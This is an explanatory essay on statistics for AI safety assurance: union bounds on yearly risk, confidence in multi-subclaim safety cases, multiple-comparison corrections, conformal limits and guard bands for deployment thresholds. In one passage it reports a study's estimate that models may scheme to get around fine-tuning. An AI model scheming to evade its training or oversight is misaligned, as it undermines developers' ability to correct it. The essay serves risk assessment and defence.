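Suppose AI developers together release twenty models a year, and each has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe that year is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. However the risks are linked, the chance can't exceed their sum, 20%, which is called the union bound. A rule that limits each model's risk to 1% therefore does not limit the yearly risk to 1%. Over five years at the same pace, the chance would be about 63% under independence, and the union bound would reach 100% and so give no information.

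If every model had the same hidden flaw, the chance of at least one catastrophe in the year could be as low as 1%, but that would be the chance of twenty catastrophes at once. The expected number is 0.2 a year whether or not the failures are linked. Links between releases therefore make a year with any catastrophe less likely, but they don't reduce the expected harm if each catastrophe does the same damage.

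Successive versions of one model probably share many of their flaws, so twenty minor updates may carry much less total risk than twenty unrelated models. The total also depends on the period the 1% covers. If each model would carry a 1% risk over a full year of use, but is replaced after two and a half weeks, the total risk for the year is about 1%. A limit "per model" is ambiguous unless it also specifies a period of use.

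To guarantee a yearly total of at most 1%, regulators could allow each of the twenty releases a risk of 0.05%. They would have to know the number of releases in advance or track how much of the allowance developers had used. No company can track this alone, because the total includes its competitors' models. A developer can meet a separate limit for every model while the total keeps growing, which is why the EU's duty to judge overall risk matters.

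Aviation has the same problem with its limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. If aircraft fly 50 million hours a year, a type of failure that just meets the limit will happen about once every 20 years, or about once every two years if they fly ten times as much. Each flight is still very safe, but only because the limit is so low.

### Safety cases with many subclaims

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer divides the main claim into subclaims, and in the simplest kind of case the argument works only if they are all true. With twenty independent subclaims, each held at 95% confidence, the chance that all are true is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If the subclaims may be dependent, that chance could be as low as zero, because the twenty 5% chances of being false add up to 100%. A system can still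 be safe when a subclaim is false, so the 36% figure doesn't imply a 64% chance that the system is unsafe.

To guarantee 99% confidence in the conclusion, the doubts about its subclaims can total at most 1%. The Bonferroni correction divides this equally, so with 20 subclaims the developer can have only 0.05% doubt about each and must be 99.95% sure of every one. Assuming the subclaims are independent lowers that requirement only to 99.9498%. A well-calibrated expert who gave subclaims 99.95% would be wrong about one in 2,000 of them, and few people have a record long enough to show that they are this reliable.

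In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), the manifesto that introduced the method of that name, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby propose multiplying the confidence in the subclaims if they are independent. Otherwise, the doubts can be added, which gives the Fréchet minimum for the combined confidence. For verbal ratings, they suggest that the product of 15 to 25 "highs" might be "medium". If "high" means 95%, the product is 46% for 15 ratings and 28% for 25, so "medium" may be too high.

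*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies the Assurance 2.0 method to a published template for an AI safety case. The template makes a cyber inability argument, which is that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk because it lacks the ability to cause serious harm. Assurance 2.0 requires assessors to check the logic first, then look for "defeaters" (reasons the argument might be wrong), and only then calculate a probability.

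The team examined one small part of the argument, the claim that the developer would take the model offline within seven days of a new type of attack. This allows one day to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case and one to shut the model down. The team gave these three subclaims illustrative probabilities of 60%, 90% and 80%, which multiply to 43%. The argument also depends on four side-claims, for example that tests of the shutdown procedure resemble real conditions. Including doubts about these side-claims reduced the product to 20% and the guaranteed minimum to zero. For 95% confidence in this part alone, each of the seven elements would need a probability of about 99.3%.

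Some of these probabilities concern future decisions, such as whether executives would shut down a profitable model. For these, Barrett and colleagues proposed a version of the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own. Their panel was 50 copies of the language model GPT-4o-mini playing 40 expert roles, such as an economist or a policy analyst. The rounds stopped when the standard deviation of the answers fell below 10 percentage points, or after five rounds. The final average gave more weight to simulated experts whose answers had stayed stable.

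The team tested the panel on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all posted after the model's training data ended. The panel's probabilities were better calibrated than the site's human forecasts, even though the humans had more recent information. This success is limited because a forecaster can be well calibrated while giving cautious, uninformative answers, and the panel's probabilities were less extreme than those on Metaculus.

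The simulated panel then estimated the chance that each of eight defeaters in the template was valid. Its estimates for seven of them were between 62% and 73%, including the concerns that serious attacks may stay undisclosed and that developers have incentives not to shut a model down. Its estimate for the eighth, that models scheme to get around fine-tuning, was 19%. If the defeaters were independent, the chance that none of them was valid would be about 1 in 3,700. However they are linked, that chance can't be more than 27%. Barrett and colleagues expected further work on the safety case to remove or reduce most of these doubts, so the figures apply to an unfinished argument.

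Across ten repeats of the whole process, the standard deviation of each estimate was only 4 to 7 percentage points. The team counted this reproducibility as an advantage of using language models. But as with SaferAI's simulated experts, consistent answers from one model can all contain the same mistake.

The study also found that the three subclaims about detection, revision and shutdown are not independent, because the same people and budget may support all three. It also found that adding a subclaim with any doubt lowers the result, so a more thorough safety case can score worse than a careless one. The careless case's higher score is misleading because it leaves out a doubt that still exists. Attacks of an unknown type are a harder problem. The template relies on monitoring to deal with them, but to accept any remaining doubt about the monitoring, assessors would have to estimate the risk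 from attacks that nobody can yet describe.

Barrett and colleagues concluded, as Bloomfield and Rushby had, that the probabilities are better for comparing versions of an argument than for stating how much confidence it deserves. Practitioners seem skeptical too. The study cites interviews with 19 people who work on safety cases, of whom 13 viewed numerical confidence negatively and one viewed it positively.

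The team also proposed a formula for deciding which defeaters to investigate first. It adds the probability that a defeater is valid to the gain in confidence from refuting it, then divides the sum by the effort required, with adjustable weights. In the team's example, a concern about slow detection of attacks scored 1.38 and one about pressure to keep the model online scored 0.85. The probabilities were 0.75 and 0.65 but the gains were only 0.08 and 0.03, so with equal weights the gains hardly affected the order. Multiplying the probability by the gain would prevent a likely but trivial defeater from coming first.

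Another proposal was to weaken the main claim. A developer could argue that the chance of damage above a certain amount is no more than a stated percentage, instead of arguing that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. It is easier to be confident in a claim that allows for some risk. Murray and colleagues make a similar argument for SaferAI's risk models. They accept that high confidence is hard to reach when a conclusion depends on many subclaims, but believe that ranges and Monte Carlo simulation still let them make some overall claims with high confidence. Gaps in those models, such as unlisted attack routes, weaken any such claim.

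### Backup arguments and shared evidence

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, no longer recommend either the product or the sum of doubts for general use. Both methods give very low confidence in the main claim of a large safety case. They also mostly ignore the structure of the argument, for example by treating a backup argument as one more thing that could be wrong.

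Suppose testing gives 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and an analysis of the code gives 90% confidence in the same claim. If either is enough to support the claim and their errors are independent, the doubts should be multiplied: 5% × 10% is 0.5%, which leaves 99.5% confidence. Multiplying the confidences instead would give 85.5%, as if the second piece of evidence had reduced confidence in the claim.

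The gain from combining the two arguments depends on their independence. Bloomfield and Rushby account for doubt about this by multiplying again, so if they are only 90% sure that the arguments are different enough, the 99.5% falls to 89.5%. That seems too pessimistic, because it is lower than the 95% from testing alone. If the arguments are not independent, the testing still supports the claim, and the Fréchet bound guarantees at least 95%. A weighted average of the two possibilities, 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, gives about 99%, provided that finding a link between the arguments doesn't reduce confidence in the tests.

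Their new method also uses a weighted average when each subclaim covers a different hazard. In one example, 60% of the risk comes from one hazard alone, 30% from another alone and 10% from everything else, including both together. The confidence for these cases is 90%, 95% and 80%, so the weighted average is 90.5%. That figure is right for the claim that the system would cope with whichever case arises, but too high for the claim that it would cope with all of them, which can't have more than 80% confidence. An AI developer who argues that a model is safe against biological misuse, cyberattacks and loss of control usually needs the stronger claim.

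The old calculations remain appropriate for some arguments. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of the seven-day shutdown from the study by Barrett and colleagues. Detecting an attack doesn't provide a backup if the shutdown fails, so a new formula can't fix that part of the argument. The developer would need better evidence for each step or a second way to limit the harm.

Shared evidence can also make the product of the subclaims' probabilities too low when several subclaims must all be true. If two subclaims at 95% rest entirely on the same evaluation, they may be right or wrong together, in which case the chance that both are true is 95% instead of 90%. In the case with twenty subclaims, if a common cause accounts for half of each subclaim's 5% doubt, the chance that all twenty are true rises from 36% to about 58%. If it accounts for only a tenth, the chance rises to 39%. Anthropic's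 eight claims about misalignment, several of which depend on the first, are probably linked in this way. If each of the eight had a probability of 95%, the product would be 66%, but the true figure could be from 60% to 95%.

With backup arguments, shared evidence has the opposite effect, because one mistake can defeat both the main argument and its backup. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, use separate rules for subclaims that must all hold and for several sources that support one claim. Their method divides an opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. With r pieces of evidence for the claim and s against it, the usual formulas are:

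belief = r/(r + s + 2)

disbelief = s/(r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2/(r + s + 2)

Eight favorable tests and no unfavorable ones give a belief of 0.8 and an uncertainty of 0.2. If a second assessor reports eight different favorable tests, all sixteen count, so belief rises to 0.89 and uncertainty falls to 0.11. If the second assessor relied on the same eight tests, Herd and colleagues would average the two opinions, which leaves belief at 0.8. Safety assessors therefore need to know where each piece of evidence came from as well as how strong it is.

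Good backup arguments can make a long safety case much more convincing. Suppose we have 95% confidence in the original argument for each of the twenty subclaims and 90% confidence in an independent backup. The doubt about each subclaim falls to 0.5%, and the chance that all twenty are true rises from 36% to about 90%, still well short of 99%. If a tenth of the original arguments' failures come from a cause that also defeats the backup, the chance is only about 83%.

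## Simultaneous coverage and when it leaves an empty guarantee

A long table of test results raises the same problem as a long safety case. Suppose a system card gives scores for twenty safety tests, each with a 95% interval. If the errors are independent, the chance that all twenty intervals contain their true scores is about 36%. There is about a 64% chance that at least one interval misses its true score, and readers can't tell from the table which one.

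The 36% is the table's simultaneous coverage, the chance that all the intervals in a set contain their true values at once. Statisticians call the other 64% the family-wise error rate, the chance of at least one error in a family of statements. For m independent statements that each have an error rate of α:

family-wise error rate = 1 − (1 − α)^m

For the developer's ten suites, the rate is 40%.

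Even when each interval in a set has close to its stated coverage, the chance that all of them are right at once can be much lower. *Calibrated Horizon-Weighted Local Projection Designs for Markov Switchbacks* (2026), a paper on experiments that switch a treatment on and off over time, reports simulations with 95% intervals at eight points on a curve. Coverage at each point was close to 95%, but all eight intervals were right at once only about 62% to 69% of the time, similar to the 66% expected if the intervals were independent.

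### The Bonferroni correction

The union bound leads to a correction that works however the errors are correlated. The family-wise error rate can't exceed the sum of the separate error rates, so it stays at or below α if those rates add up to α. The Bonferroni correction gives each of the m statements an equal share, α/m. With twenty intervals and an overall rate of 5%, each interval can miss 0.25% of the time, so the developer reports 99.75% intervals, which extend 3.02 standard errors to each side instead of 1.96. For a suite with a standard error of 0.04, the half-width grows from 0.078 to 0.121.

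The correction is only slightly conservative when errors are independent, since the simultaneous coverage is then 0.9975²⁰, or 95.1%. It is more conservative when errors are correlated. If all twenty errors were perfectly correlated, the corrected intervals would have simultaneous coverage of 99.75%, and ordinary 95% intervals would have been enough to reach 95%.

The shares don't have to be equal. A developer who cares most about a suite on biological weapons could give it 2 percentage points of the 5% error and divide the other 3 among the remaining nineteen suites. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the same approach to certify that a set of strategies meets several objectives. The analyst has to fix the shares before validation starts, but the validation runs for different objectives don't have to be independent.

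### Alternatives to Bonferroni

The Šidák correction solves the formula for independent errors exactly, which gives each statement an error rate of 1 − (1 − α)^(1/m). For twenty statements, this is 0.256%, barely above Bonferroni's 0.25%. Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, notes that the correction is exact only under independence and otherwise valid only for certain kinds of positive dependence. Two-sided intervals whose errors jointly follow a bell curve are one safe case. *Certified Domain Consistency for Multi-Domain Retrieval* (2026) compares the two corrections on a system that searches documents from several fields. The certified figure for one dataset was 0.709 with Bonferroni and 0.693 with Šidák, and the published guarantees use Bonferroni because it needs no assumption about dependence.

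Holm's method improves on Bonferroni for yes-or-no claims. Suppose a developer wants to claim that the failure rate is below 1% on each of 50 suites. The developer ranks the claims from the strongest evidence to the weakest, tests the first at an error rate of α/50, the second at α/49 and so on, and stops at the first claim that doesn't pass. If five of the 50 claims are false, at most 45 true ones can come before the first false one, so the developer tests the first false one at α/5 or stricter. By the union bound, the chance of accepting any of the five false claims is at most α.

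Holm's method always accepts at least as many claims as Bonferroni, but the intervals that match it are uninformative for exactly those claims that pass (Schultzberg, 2026, *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner*). The developer would learn that a failure rate is below 1%, but not whether the limit is 0.9% or 0.01%, and a composite metric needs that number. Spotify's experimentation platform, which Schultzberg works on, supports only Bonferroni for this reason. The company seems to lose little by this choice. In an analysis of 1,296 Spotify experiments and a simulation, Holm and a related method raised the share of changes that the company would adopt by at most 4 to 5 percentage points, and the gain was close to zero when few of the measured effects were real.

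A joint ellipsoid uses the correlations between errors, as in the confidence regions that Sokolov and colleagues built for the SAFE AI metrics. With two components, the corrected intervals form a rectangle of plausible pairs, while the ellipsoid is an ellipse that leaves out the corners. *Confidence Regions for Multiple Outcomes, Effect Modifiers, and Other Multiple Comparisons* (Zivich, Cole and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the effects of an HIV treatment on two types of immune cell, where the ellipse had a smaller area than the rectangle. To get a separate range for each component, however, the analyst has to draw the smallest box around the ellipsoid, and this box widens as components are added. For 50 components, it extends 8.2 standard errors to each side, compared with 3.29 for Bonferroni.

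The best general method is usually to estimate the distribution of the largest error. The analyst runs a paired bootstrap, divides each component's error in each sample by that component's standard error, and records the largest result. The 95th percentile of these largest errors then replaces 1.96 in every interval. Montiel Olea and Plagborg-Møller (2017), in *Simultaneous Confidence Bands*, call the result a sup-t band. Among methods that extend every interval by the same number of standard errors, it gives the narrowest intervals with the right simultaneous coverage in large samples. In their two economic applications, it was 35% and 15% narrower than the Bonferroni band.

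The gain is larger when the correlations are stronger. When Zivich and colleagues increased the number of points estimated on a curve from 50 to 1,000, the Bonferroni value rose from 3.29 to 4.06, but the sup-t value stayed at about 2.80 because neighboring points on a curve have almost the same error. In the switchback simulations, the sup-t values for eight points were 2.74 to 2.77, compared with 2.73 for Bonferroni. An exact sup-t value can't be higher than Bonferroni's, so the small excess is probably simulation noise, and sup-t gave no improvement there.

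If a model passes all 100 items in a safety suite, every bootstrap sample of those items also has 100 passes, so the estimated error is zero. A developer whose model passes every item in several suites needs exact confidence limits with the Bonferroni correction instead.

### Cheap and costly corrections

Suppose a developer makes 50 statements with an overall error rate of 5%, split evenly so that each gets 0.1%. How much this correction weakens a statement varies greatly with the type of statement.

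| Requirement for each statement | One statement | 50 statements | 1,000 statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal interval: standard errors to each side | 1.96 | 3.29 | 4.06 |
| Failure rate below 0.1%: trials without a failure | 2,995 | 6,905 | 9,899 |
| Split conformal prediction: calibration points | 19 | 999 | 19,999 |

Intervals based on a bell curve become about 1.7 times as wide with 50 statements. To return to the original width, the developer would need 2.8 times as many test items. Going from 50 statements to 1,000 widens the intervals by only another 23%.

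For trials without a failure, the exact version of the rule of three is:

trials needed = ln(α)/ln(1 − f)

*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for deciding whether to deploy AI systems, gives 2,995 as the number of trials needed to rule out a failure rate of 0.1% at 95% confidence. Correcting for simultaneous coverage of 50 components turns the rule of three into roughly a rule of seven, so each component needs 6,905 trials. The total is about 345,000 trials, compared with 150,000 without the correction.

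Split conformal prediction is a way to put limits on individual predictions without assuming a bell curve. Suppose a developer uses an AI grader's harm ratings to predict the ratings that human experts would give. The developer collects n calibration answers that both have rated and ranks them by the gap between the two ratings. If a new answer is of the same kind, its gap is equally likely to fall in any of the n + 1 positions in this ranking. The limit with error rate α is therefore the calibration gap at this rank:

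rank = (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up

With 19 calibration points and α at 5%, the rank is 19, so the limit is the largest gap in the calibration set. With 18 points the rank is still 19, but there is no 19th gap, so the method returns an infinite limit. When α is 0.1%, a finite limit requires at least 999 points. With exactly 999, the limit is again the largest gap, which may be too wide to be useful.

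Conformal prediction needs so much more data because it assumes so little about how errors are distributed. If errors follow a bell curve, an analyst who has seen only 100 cases can still calculate the error size that one case in 1,000 exceeds. Without that assumption, the analyst needs about 1,000 cases to estimate it. Corrected normal intervals need less data, but they are reliable only if the bell curve is still accurate 3.29 standard errors from the center, where developers have the least data to check it.

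Some limits for pass rates need no bell curve and still have a modest correction. *Learning Rational Strategies* uses this one, with an overall error rate of δ:

half-width = √(ln(2m/δ)/(2n))

Because the number of statements m is inside a logarithm, going from one statement to 50 widens the interval by only 44%. But this interval is wider than the normal interval to begin with. With 100 items, its half-width is 0.136 for one statement and 0.195 for each of 50. The normal interval for a score of 0.80 has a half-width of 0.078 before correction and 0.132 after it.

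### Empty guarantees

A vacuous guarantee is a valid bound that rules nothing out. The easiest way to produce one is to combine statements whose error rates add up to 1. Srivastava's lower limit for the simultaneous coverage of several intervals is 1 minus the sum of their error rates, which is 50% for ten 95% intervals and zero for twenty. The result is also zero for a safety case with twenty subclaims at 95%. The true simultaneous coverage may be much higher, but the limit does not guarantee that.

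Having too few calibration points has the same effect, because the limit becomes infinite and includes every possible value. If the harm ratings run from 0 to 10, the prediction for each answer becomes "between 0 and 10", which is always right. Software can hide the problem by returning the largest calibration gap when the rank is too high. The limit then looks informative but no longer has the coverage the developer asked for.

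Confidence intervals can also become wider than the metric's range. Suppose experts try five times to get past a model's safeguards in each of 50 areas, and never succeed. For a single area, the upper limit on their success rate is 45%. After correction for 50 areas, it rises to 75%, which is a weak guarantee. With only three attempts in each area, the square-root formula above gives a half-width of 1.13. That interval excludes no possible success rate, since the rate must lie between 0 and 1.

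In all these cases, the developer should say that the evidence supports no guarantee. The document-search system in *Certified Domain Consistency* returns nothing for a field when that field's certified bound isn't above zero. Srivastava similarly recommends recording an abstention, with a reason, when the evidence is insufficient for an estimate. The claim then counts as unresolved, and the remaining risk never appears as zero.

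### Averages of corrected intervals

When a developer corrects the component intervals and then combines them, the interval for the composite can be wider than necessary. For the ten suites, the Bonferroni correction gives each interval an error rate of 0.5% and a half-width of 0.112. If all ten intervals contain their true scores, the true average must lie within 0.112 of the measured average. This limit is valid, but it allows for all ten errors being as large as possible in the same direction.

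The half-width for the average is 0.025 if the errors are independent and 0.078 if they are fully correlated, and no other pattern of correlation can make it larger than 0.078. A developer who knows nothing about the correlations can therefore use 0.078 and would never need the corrected 0.112. The correction protects ten separate statements, but the average is a single reported quantity, for which Zivich and colleagues say an ordinary interval is appropriate.

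This holds only if the developer fixed the formula for the composite in advance. Someone who sees the ten scores first can choose weights that emphasize the lucky ones. A joint ellipsoid accounts for this choice because it gives valid limits for every possible weighting at once. With ten independent suites, its half-width for the plain average is 0.054, about twice the half-width for weights fixed in advance but half that of the averaged Bonferroni intervals.

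Fisher, Herbst and colleagues (2026), in *Multivariate conformal uncertainty propagation in multitask atomistic simulation*, measured these differences on predictions about silicon crystals. One quantity they predicted was the energy needed to remove an atom, which is a difference between two predicted energies, so errors that affect both partly cancel. They calibrated the two energies separately with a Bonferroni correction and compared the result with intervals calibrated on the difference itself. The Bonferroni intervals were up to 2.3 times as wide. Part of that gap arises because the narrower intervals contained the true value less often, although both methods met their coverage targets on average.

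The comparison was fairer for a second target, three constants that describe how a crystal responds to deformation. When the team started from predicted stresses, ellipsoids based on the predicted correlations had coverage similar to that of the Bonferroni sets and were consistently smaller. When it started from 24 predicted energies, the Bonferroni correction allowed no misses in the calibration data at stricter coverage targets, so the sets could not widen any further and their coverage fell short. The team attributes the shortfall partly to its small dataset and partly to approximations in how it checked the results.

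AI developers would probably gain less from ellipsoids. The crystal model predicts correlations, many of them strong, from the similarity between atomic structures. A developer has to estimate the correlations between safety scores from test data, and an error in those estimates would make the ellipsoid too small in some directions.

### Claims that every component is safe

Some joint verdicts need no correction for multiple testing. Suppose a developer will declare a model safe only if all twenty of its components pass their tests, and each test has at most a 5% chance of passing an unsafe component. If any component is unsafe, the model can be wrongly declared safe only if that component passes its test, so the chance of a wrong "safe" verdict is at most 5%, no matter how many other tests there are or how their errors are correlated. Statisticians call this procedure an intersection-union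 test.

*CIVeX* (2026) applies the same logic to AI agents that change databases and other computer systems. Its verifier uses several causal models of an action's effects and assumes that one is correct. It allows the action only if the lower confidence limit on the benefit is at least zero under every model. It can therefore allow a harmful action only if the limit from the correct model is wrong, so the overall error rate is the same as for one limit. If a favorable limit under any one model were enough, the verifier would have to divide the error rate by the number of models.

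Requiring a model to pass every test makes safe models fail more often. If all twenty components are safe and each has a 90% chance of passing, the model passes every test only 12% of the time when the results are independent. To give a safe model at least an 80% chance of passing, a developer can limit the chance of a wrong failure to 1% on each test, which keeps the total to at most 20%. Raising each test's chance of passing a safe component from 90% to 99% takes about 1.8 times as many items if the chance of passing an unsafe component stays at 5%.

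The exemption covers only the verdict. If the developer also publishes the twenty limits and wants readers to rely on all of them, those limits need a correction for simultaneous coverage. The verdict also means only that each component meets its own standard, and twenty small risks can still add up to a large one.

Schultzberg's advice for product experiments applies this distinction. Spotify adopts a change if at least one success metric improves and all the guardrail metrics (checks that nothing important gets worse) pass. With two success metrics and ten guardrails, the correction should divide the 5% error rate by two instead of twelve, so each success metric is tested at 2.5% instead of 0.4%. Part of the reasoning doesn't carry over to AI safety, because Schultzberg considers it correct to adopt a change that truly improves a success metric, even if a guardrail passed by mistake. For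 an AI developer, releasing a useful but dangerous model is the main error to avoid. The intersection-union test still limits that error to 5%, but this may be too high for a catastrophic risk, whatever the number of tests.

### Searches for alarms and repeated tests

A correction is necessary when any single result is enough to draw a conclusion. If an evaluator tests a harmless model for 50 dangerous abilities, with a 5% error rate for each test, the chance of at least one false alarm is 92%. The Bonferroni correction reduces that chance to at most 5%.

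In safety work, however, the correction makes evaluators more likely to miss a real danger, which is the more dangerous mistake. Suppose a real danger raises a test score by three standard errors. A one-sided test at 5% detects it 91% of the time, but one at 0.1% detects it only 46% of the time. A better plan is to screen at 5%, expect two or three false alarms, and retest the flagged abilities with new items. The evaluator can then apply the correction to the second round, which has fewer tests and more items per test.

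Another option is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false, with the Benjamini–Hochberg method. Schultzberg argues against it for product decisions because each false positive leads to a specific mistake. He cites an estimate that about 70% of the effects tested on another company's platform were really zero. The same argument applies to claims that a model is safe, but it is weaker for a first screen, where a false alarm only leads to an extra test.

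Repeating a test until the model passes is also a search for one favorable result. An unsafe model with a 5% chance of passing each time has a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten independent attempts. Changing the model between attempts doesn't solve this, since each version that is still unsafe gets another chance to pass. One solution is to allow the first attempt an error rate of 2.5% and halve the rate for each later attempt. This keeps the total chance of passing an unsafe model below 5% however many attempts there are, but by the fifth attempt the model has to pass a test with an error rate of only 0.16%.

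*RubricWorld* (2026) raises this issue for a system that repeatedly edits the scoring instructions of AI graders. The certificate for each edit divides its error rate among the statements about that edit alone. A claim about all the edits together has to account for the statements from every round. With twenty edits, each certified at 95%, the 5% error rates would add up to 100%, and the guarantee for the whole series would again be empty.

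Checking results as they arrive creates another version of the problem, because each look is another chance to stop on a lucky result. Spotify mostly uses group sequential tests, which divide the allowed error among the planned looks. Schultzberg recommends Bonferroni here too, since each metric then has its own share of the allowed error and can follow its own schedule.

Choosing a cutoff after seeing the data is also a search. *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (2026) deals with audits of how much a system reveals about individual records in its data. The result of such an audit depends on a cutoff, and the auditor wants to use the one that gives the clearest result. The guarantee still holds if the auditor applies a Bonferroni correction across all the candidate cutoffs, but each limit becomes looser with more candidates.

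### A lower estimate without a guarantee

Bonferroni limits are often higher than the observed error rate, so Li tried using measured correlations to lower them for AI agents that analyze network traffic in two steps. The first step classifies traffic into one of five categories, such as a denial-of-service attack, and the second identifies which of four variants of the attack it is. Each step uses conformal prediction to produce a set of possible answers, and the agent makes an error if either set leaves out the correct answer. Li tested six open language models on two datasets, for 12 combinations.

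With an error rate of 5% for each step, the Bonferroni limit for the whole process is 0.100. The exact chance of an error is the sum of the two steps' error rates minus the chance that both go wrong on the same case. Li approximated it with the correlation ρ between the two steps' errors:

estimate = α₁ + α₂ − ρ√(α₁(1 − α₁)α₂(1 − α₂))

The average correlation of 0.298 gives an estimated error rate of 0.086. The observed rate averaged 0.073, so the estimate was cautiously high but closer to the observed rate than the Bonferroni limit was.

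The lower figure carries no guarantee because ρ is itself an estimate. If the test data overstate the true correlation, the formula subtracts too much. The observed error rate was higher than the estimate in two of the 12 combinations, by 0.008 and 0.002. The average also hides a large difference between the datasets. The mean correlation was 0.58 on one and only 0.01 on the other, so an operator who carried over the first figure to the second dataset would have been badly overconfident. (One combination had an observed rate of 0.106, above even the Bonferroni limit. This doesn't contradict the limit, which applies to the average over many random calibration sets and not to each one.)

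The correlation between two steps can be misleading, as it was in an earlier version of Li's experiment. The second step in that version was to name the attack technique, but in all 20,958 cases that Li checked, the technique was just another name for the category from the first step. The two steps could hardly fail separately, so their correlation was 0.78. The estimate seemed to be 37% below the Bonferroni limit, but the reduction was 14% when the second task was separate from the first.

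With three or more steps, knowing the exact correlation between every pair isn't enough to determine the overall risk. Li gives an example in which each of three steps fails half the time and each pair fails together 27% of the time. In one version, no steps fail 27% of the time, exactly two fail 69% of the time and all three fail 4% of the time. In the other, no steps fail 4% of the time, exactly one fails 69% of the time and all three fail 27% of the time. Every pair has the same correlation in both versions, but the chance of at least one failure is 73% in the first and 96% in the second.

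Subtracting pairwise overlaps from the sum of the error rates gives a valid upper limit on the risk if the chosen pairs connect all the steps without forming a loop. Subtracting the overlap of every pair gives a lower limit, which is useless as a guarantee. For three steps that each fail 5% of the time, with each pair failing together 2% of the time, the union bound is 15%. Subtracting two overlaps gives an upper limit of 11%, and subtracting all three gives a lower limit of 9%. To keep the guarantee, the analyst has to use confidence limits for the error rates and overlaps instead of the measured values.

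An operator who can test the whole process at once can use the simpler method of counting the cases with any error and calculating an exact upper limit on their share. Li did this at 95% confidence. With 397 test cases from one dataset and 109 from the other, the limit averaged 0.124, which was worse than Bonferroni. With 3,500 and 1,376 cases, it fell to 0.086, which happens to equal the correlation-based estimate but comes with a guarantee. Five of the 12 combinations of model and dataset still had limits of about 0.10 or higher.

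All these guarantees assume that new cases resemble the ones used for calibration. Li took classifiers calibrated on one dataset and ran them on traffic from the other, in 12 tests of 2,000 cases each. The prediction sets left out the correct category in every case, even for a model whose top choice was right 78% of the time. At least 96% of the sets in each test were empty, so an operator could have noticed the problem without knowing the correct answers.

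## Comparing an uncertain score with a threshold

The simplest way to decide whether a risk score is acceptable is to compare it with a limit and ignore its error bar. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives an example in which an organization accepts an AI system for deployment because its estimated risk score is 0.18 and the limit is 0.25. The example gives no standard error, but the strength of the conclusion depends on it. If errors are normally distributed, the chance that the true score is above 0.25 is about 1 in 4,300 with a standard error of 0.02 and about 16% with a standard error of 0.07.

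Calculating these chances also requires assuming that, before the test, every possible true value was equally likely. The possible true values then spread around the estimate in the same way that measurement errors spread around the truth. If that spread is symmetric and the estimate is exactly at the limit, the true value is equally likely to be on either side, so the developer has a 50% chance of being wrong whether the model passes or fails. More testing narrows the spread, but if the estimate stays at the limit, the chance of being wrong is still 50%.

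Information about similar models can change the 50% chance that a model scoring exactly at the threshold has a true score below it. Suppose the minimum safety score is 0.80, and a model scores 0.80 with a standard error of 0.04. If the true scores of similar models vary around 0.85 with a standard deviation of 0.04, the best estimate of this model's true score is 0.825, and the chance that it is below 0.80 is 19%. But few developers have enough similar models to rely on this, and a new model may differ from its predecessors in the ability that the test measures.

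### Intervals, one-sided limits and guard bands

Laboratories face the same problem when they certify that a voltmeter or a grocery scale meets its specification. *Evaluation of measurement data* (JCGM, 2012), a guide by a committee of international measurement and standards organizations, calls comparing an estimate directly with a limit "simple acceptance". It also covers stricter rules for cases where one kind of mistake is worse than the other.

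One stricter rule requires the whole 95% interval to be on the safe side of the limit. Each of the ten suites in the earlier example has a score of 0.80 and an interval from 0.72 to 0.88, so it would pass a limit of 0.70 but not one of 0.75. The chance that the true score is below the interval is only 2.5%, because the other 2.5% is the chance that it is above the interval, where it would still meet either limit.

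A one-sided 95% confidence limit puts the whole 5% error probability on the unsafe side, so it is 1.645 standard errors below the score instead of the 1.96 used for a two-sided interval. This raises the lower limit from 0.722 to 0.734. A "95%" rule can therefore allow a 2.5% or a 5% chance of a wrong pass, depending on whether the developer uses the two-sided or the one-sided limit.

A guard band is a gap between the threshold and a stricter pass mark. With a threshold of 0.75, a standard error of 0.04 and a guard band of two standard errors, the pass mark is 0.83. A model that scores exactly 0.83 has a 2.3% chance of a true score below 0.75, and a higher score makes that chance smaller. When the guard band is a multiple of the standard error, applying it is equivalent to requiring the score's one-sided lower confidence limit to meet the threshold.

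A guard band can also be a fixed safety margin. *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (2026) uses one for a system intended for tasks such as identifying rescue zones underground. The system had learned 95 classes, 53 of which were absent from the new measurements. Random guessing would pick an absent class 55.8% of the time, and the study set the system's ceiling for such errors at half that rate, 27.9%. This margin is generous, but its width does not depend on the size of the measurement error. The study used no guard band for its other main criterion, which compares a point estimate of performance with a multiple of chance.

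Fixed margins are useful for errors that the standard error leaves out. JCGM assumes that the laboratory has already corrected for every significant systematic error it knows about. AI developers usually can't do this, because they don't know the size of the elicitation gap. Adding test items shrinks a guard band based on the standard error but doesn't shrink the elicitation gap, so a developer needs a separate allowance for each. Suppose the limit on a test of dangerous capabilities is 50%, the standard error is 2 percentage points, and the developer judges that 10 points is a reasonable allowance for elicitation. With a further margin of 2.33 standard errors, the model would have to score below about 35%.

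### Pass, fail or undecided

Some scores are too close to the threshold to support a clear pass or fail. Sokolov and colleagues propose three verdicts: pass if the whole interval is above the threshold, fail if it is all below, and undecided if the threshold falls inside it.

Their example is a certificate for the agent with two checks from their simulation. The combined score was 0.808, with a 95% interval from 0.768 to 0.847. The agent passes at a threshold of 0.75 because the whole interval is above it. A threshold of 0.80 falls inside the interval, so the verdict is undecided and the case goes to further review. The interval implies a standard error of about 0.02, which gives a chance of about 0.2% that the true score is below 0.75 and about 35% that it is below 0.80. Simple acceptance would pass the agent at both thresholds.

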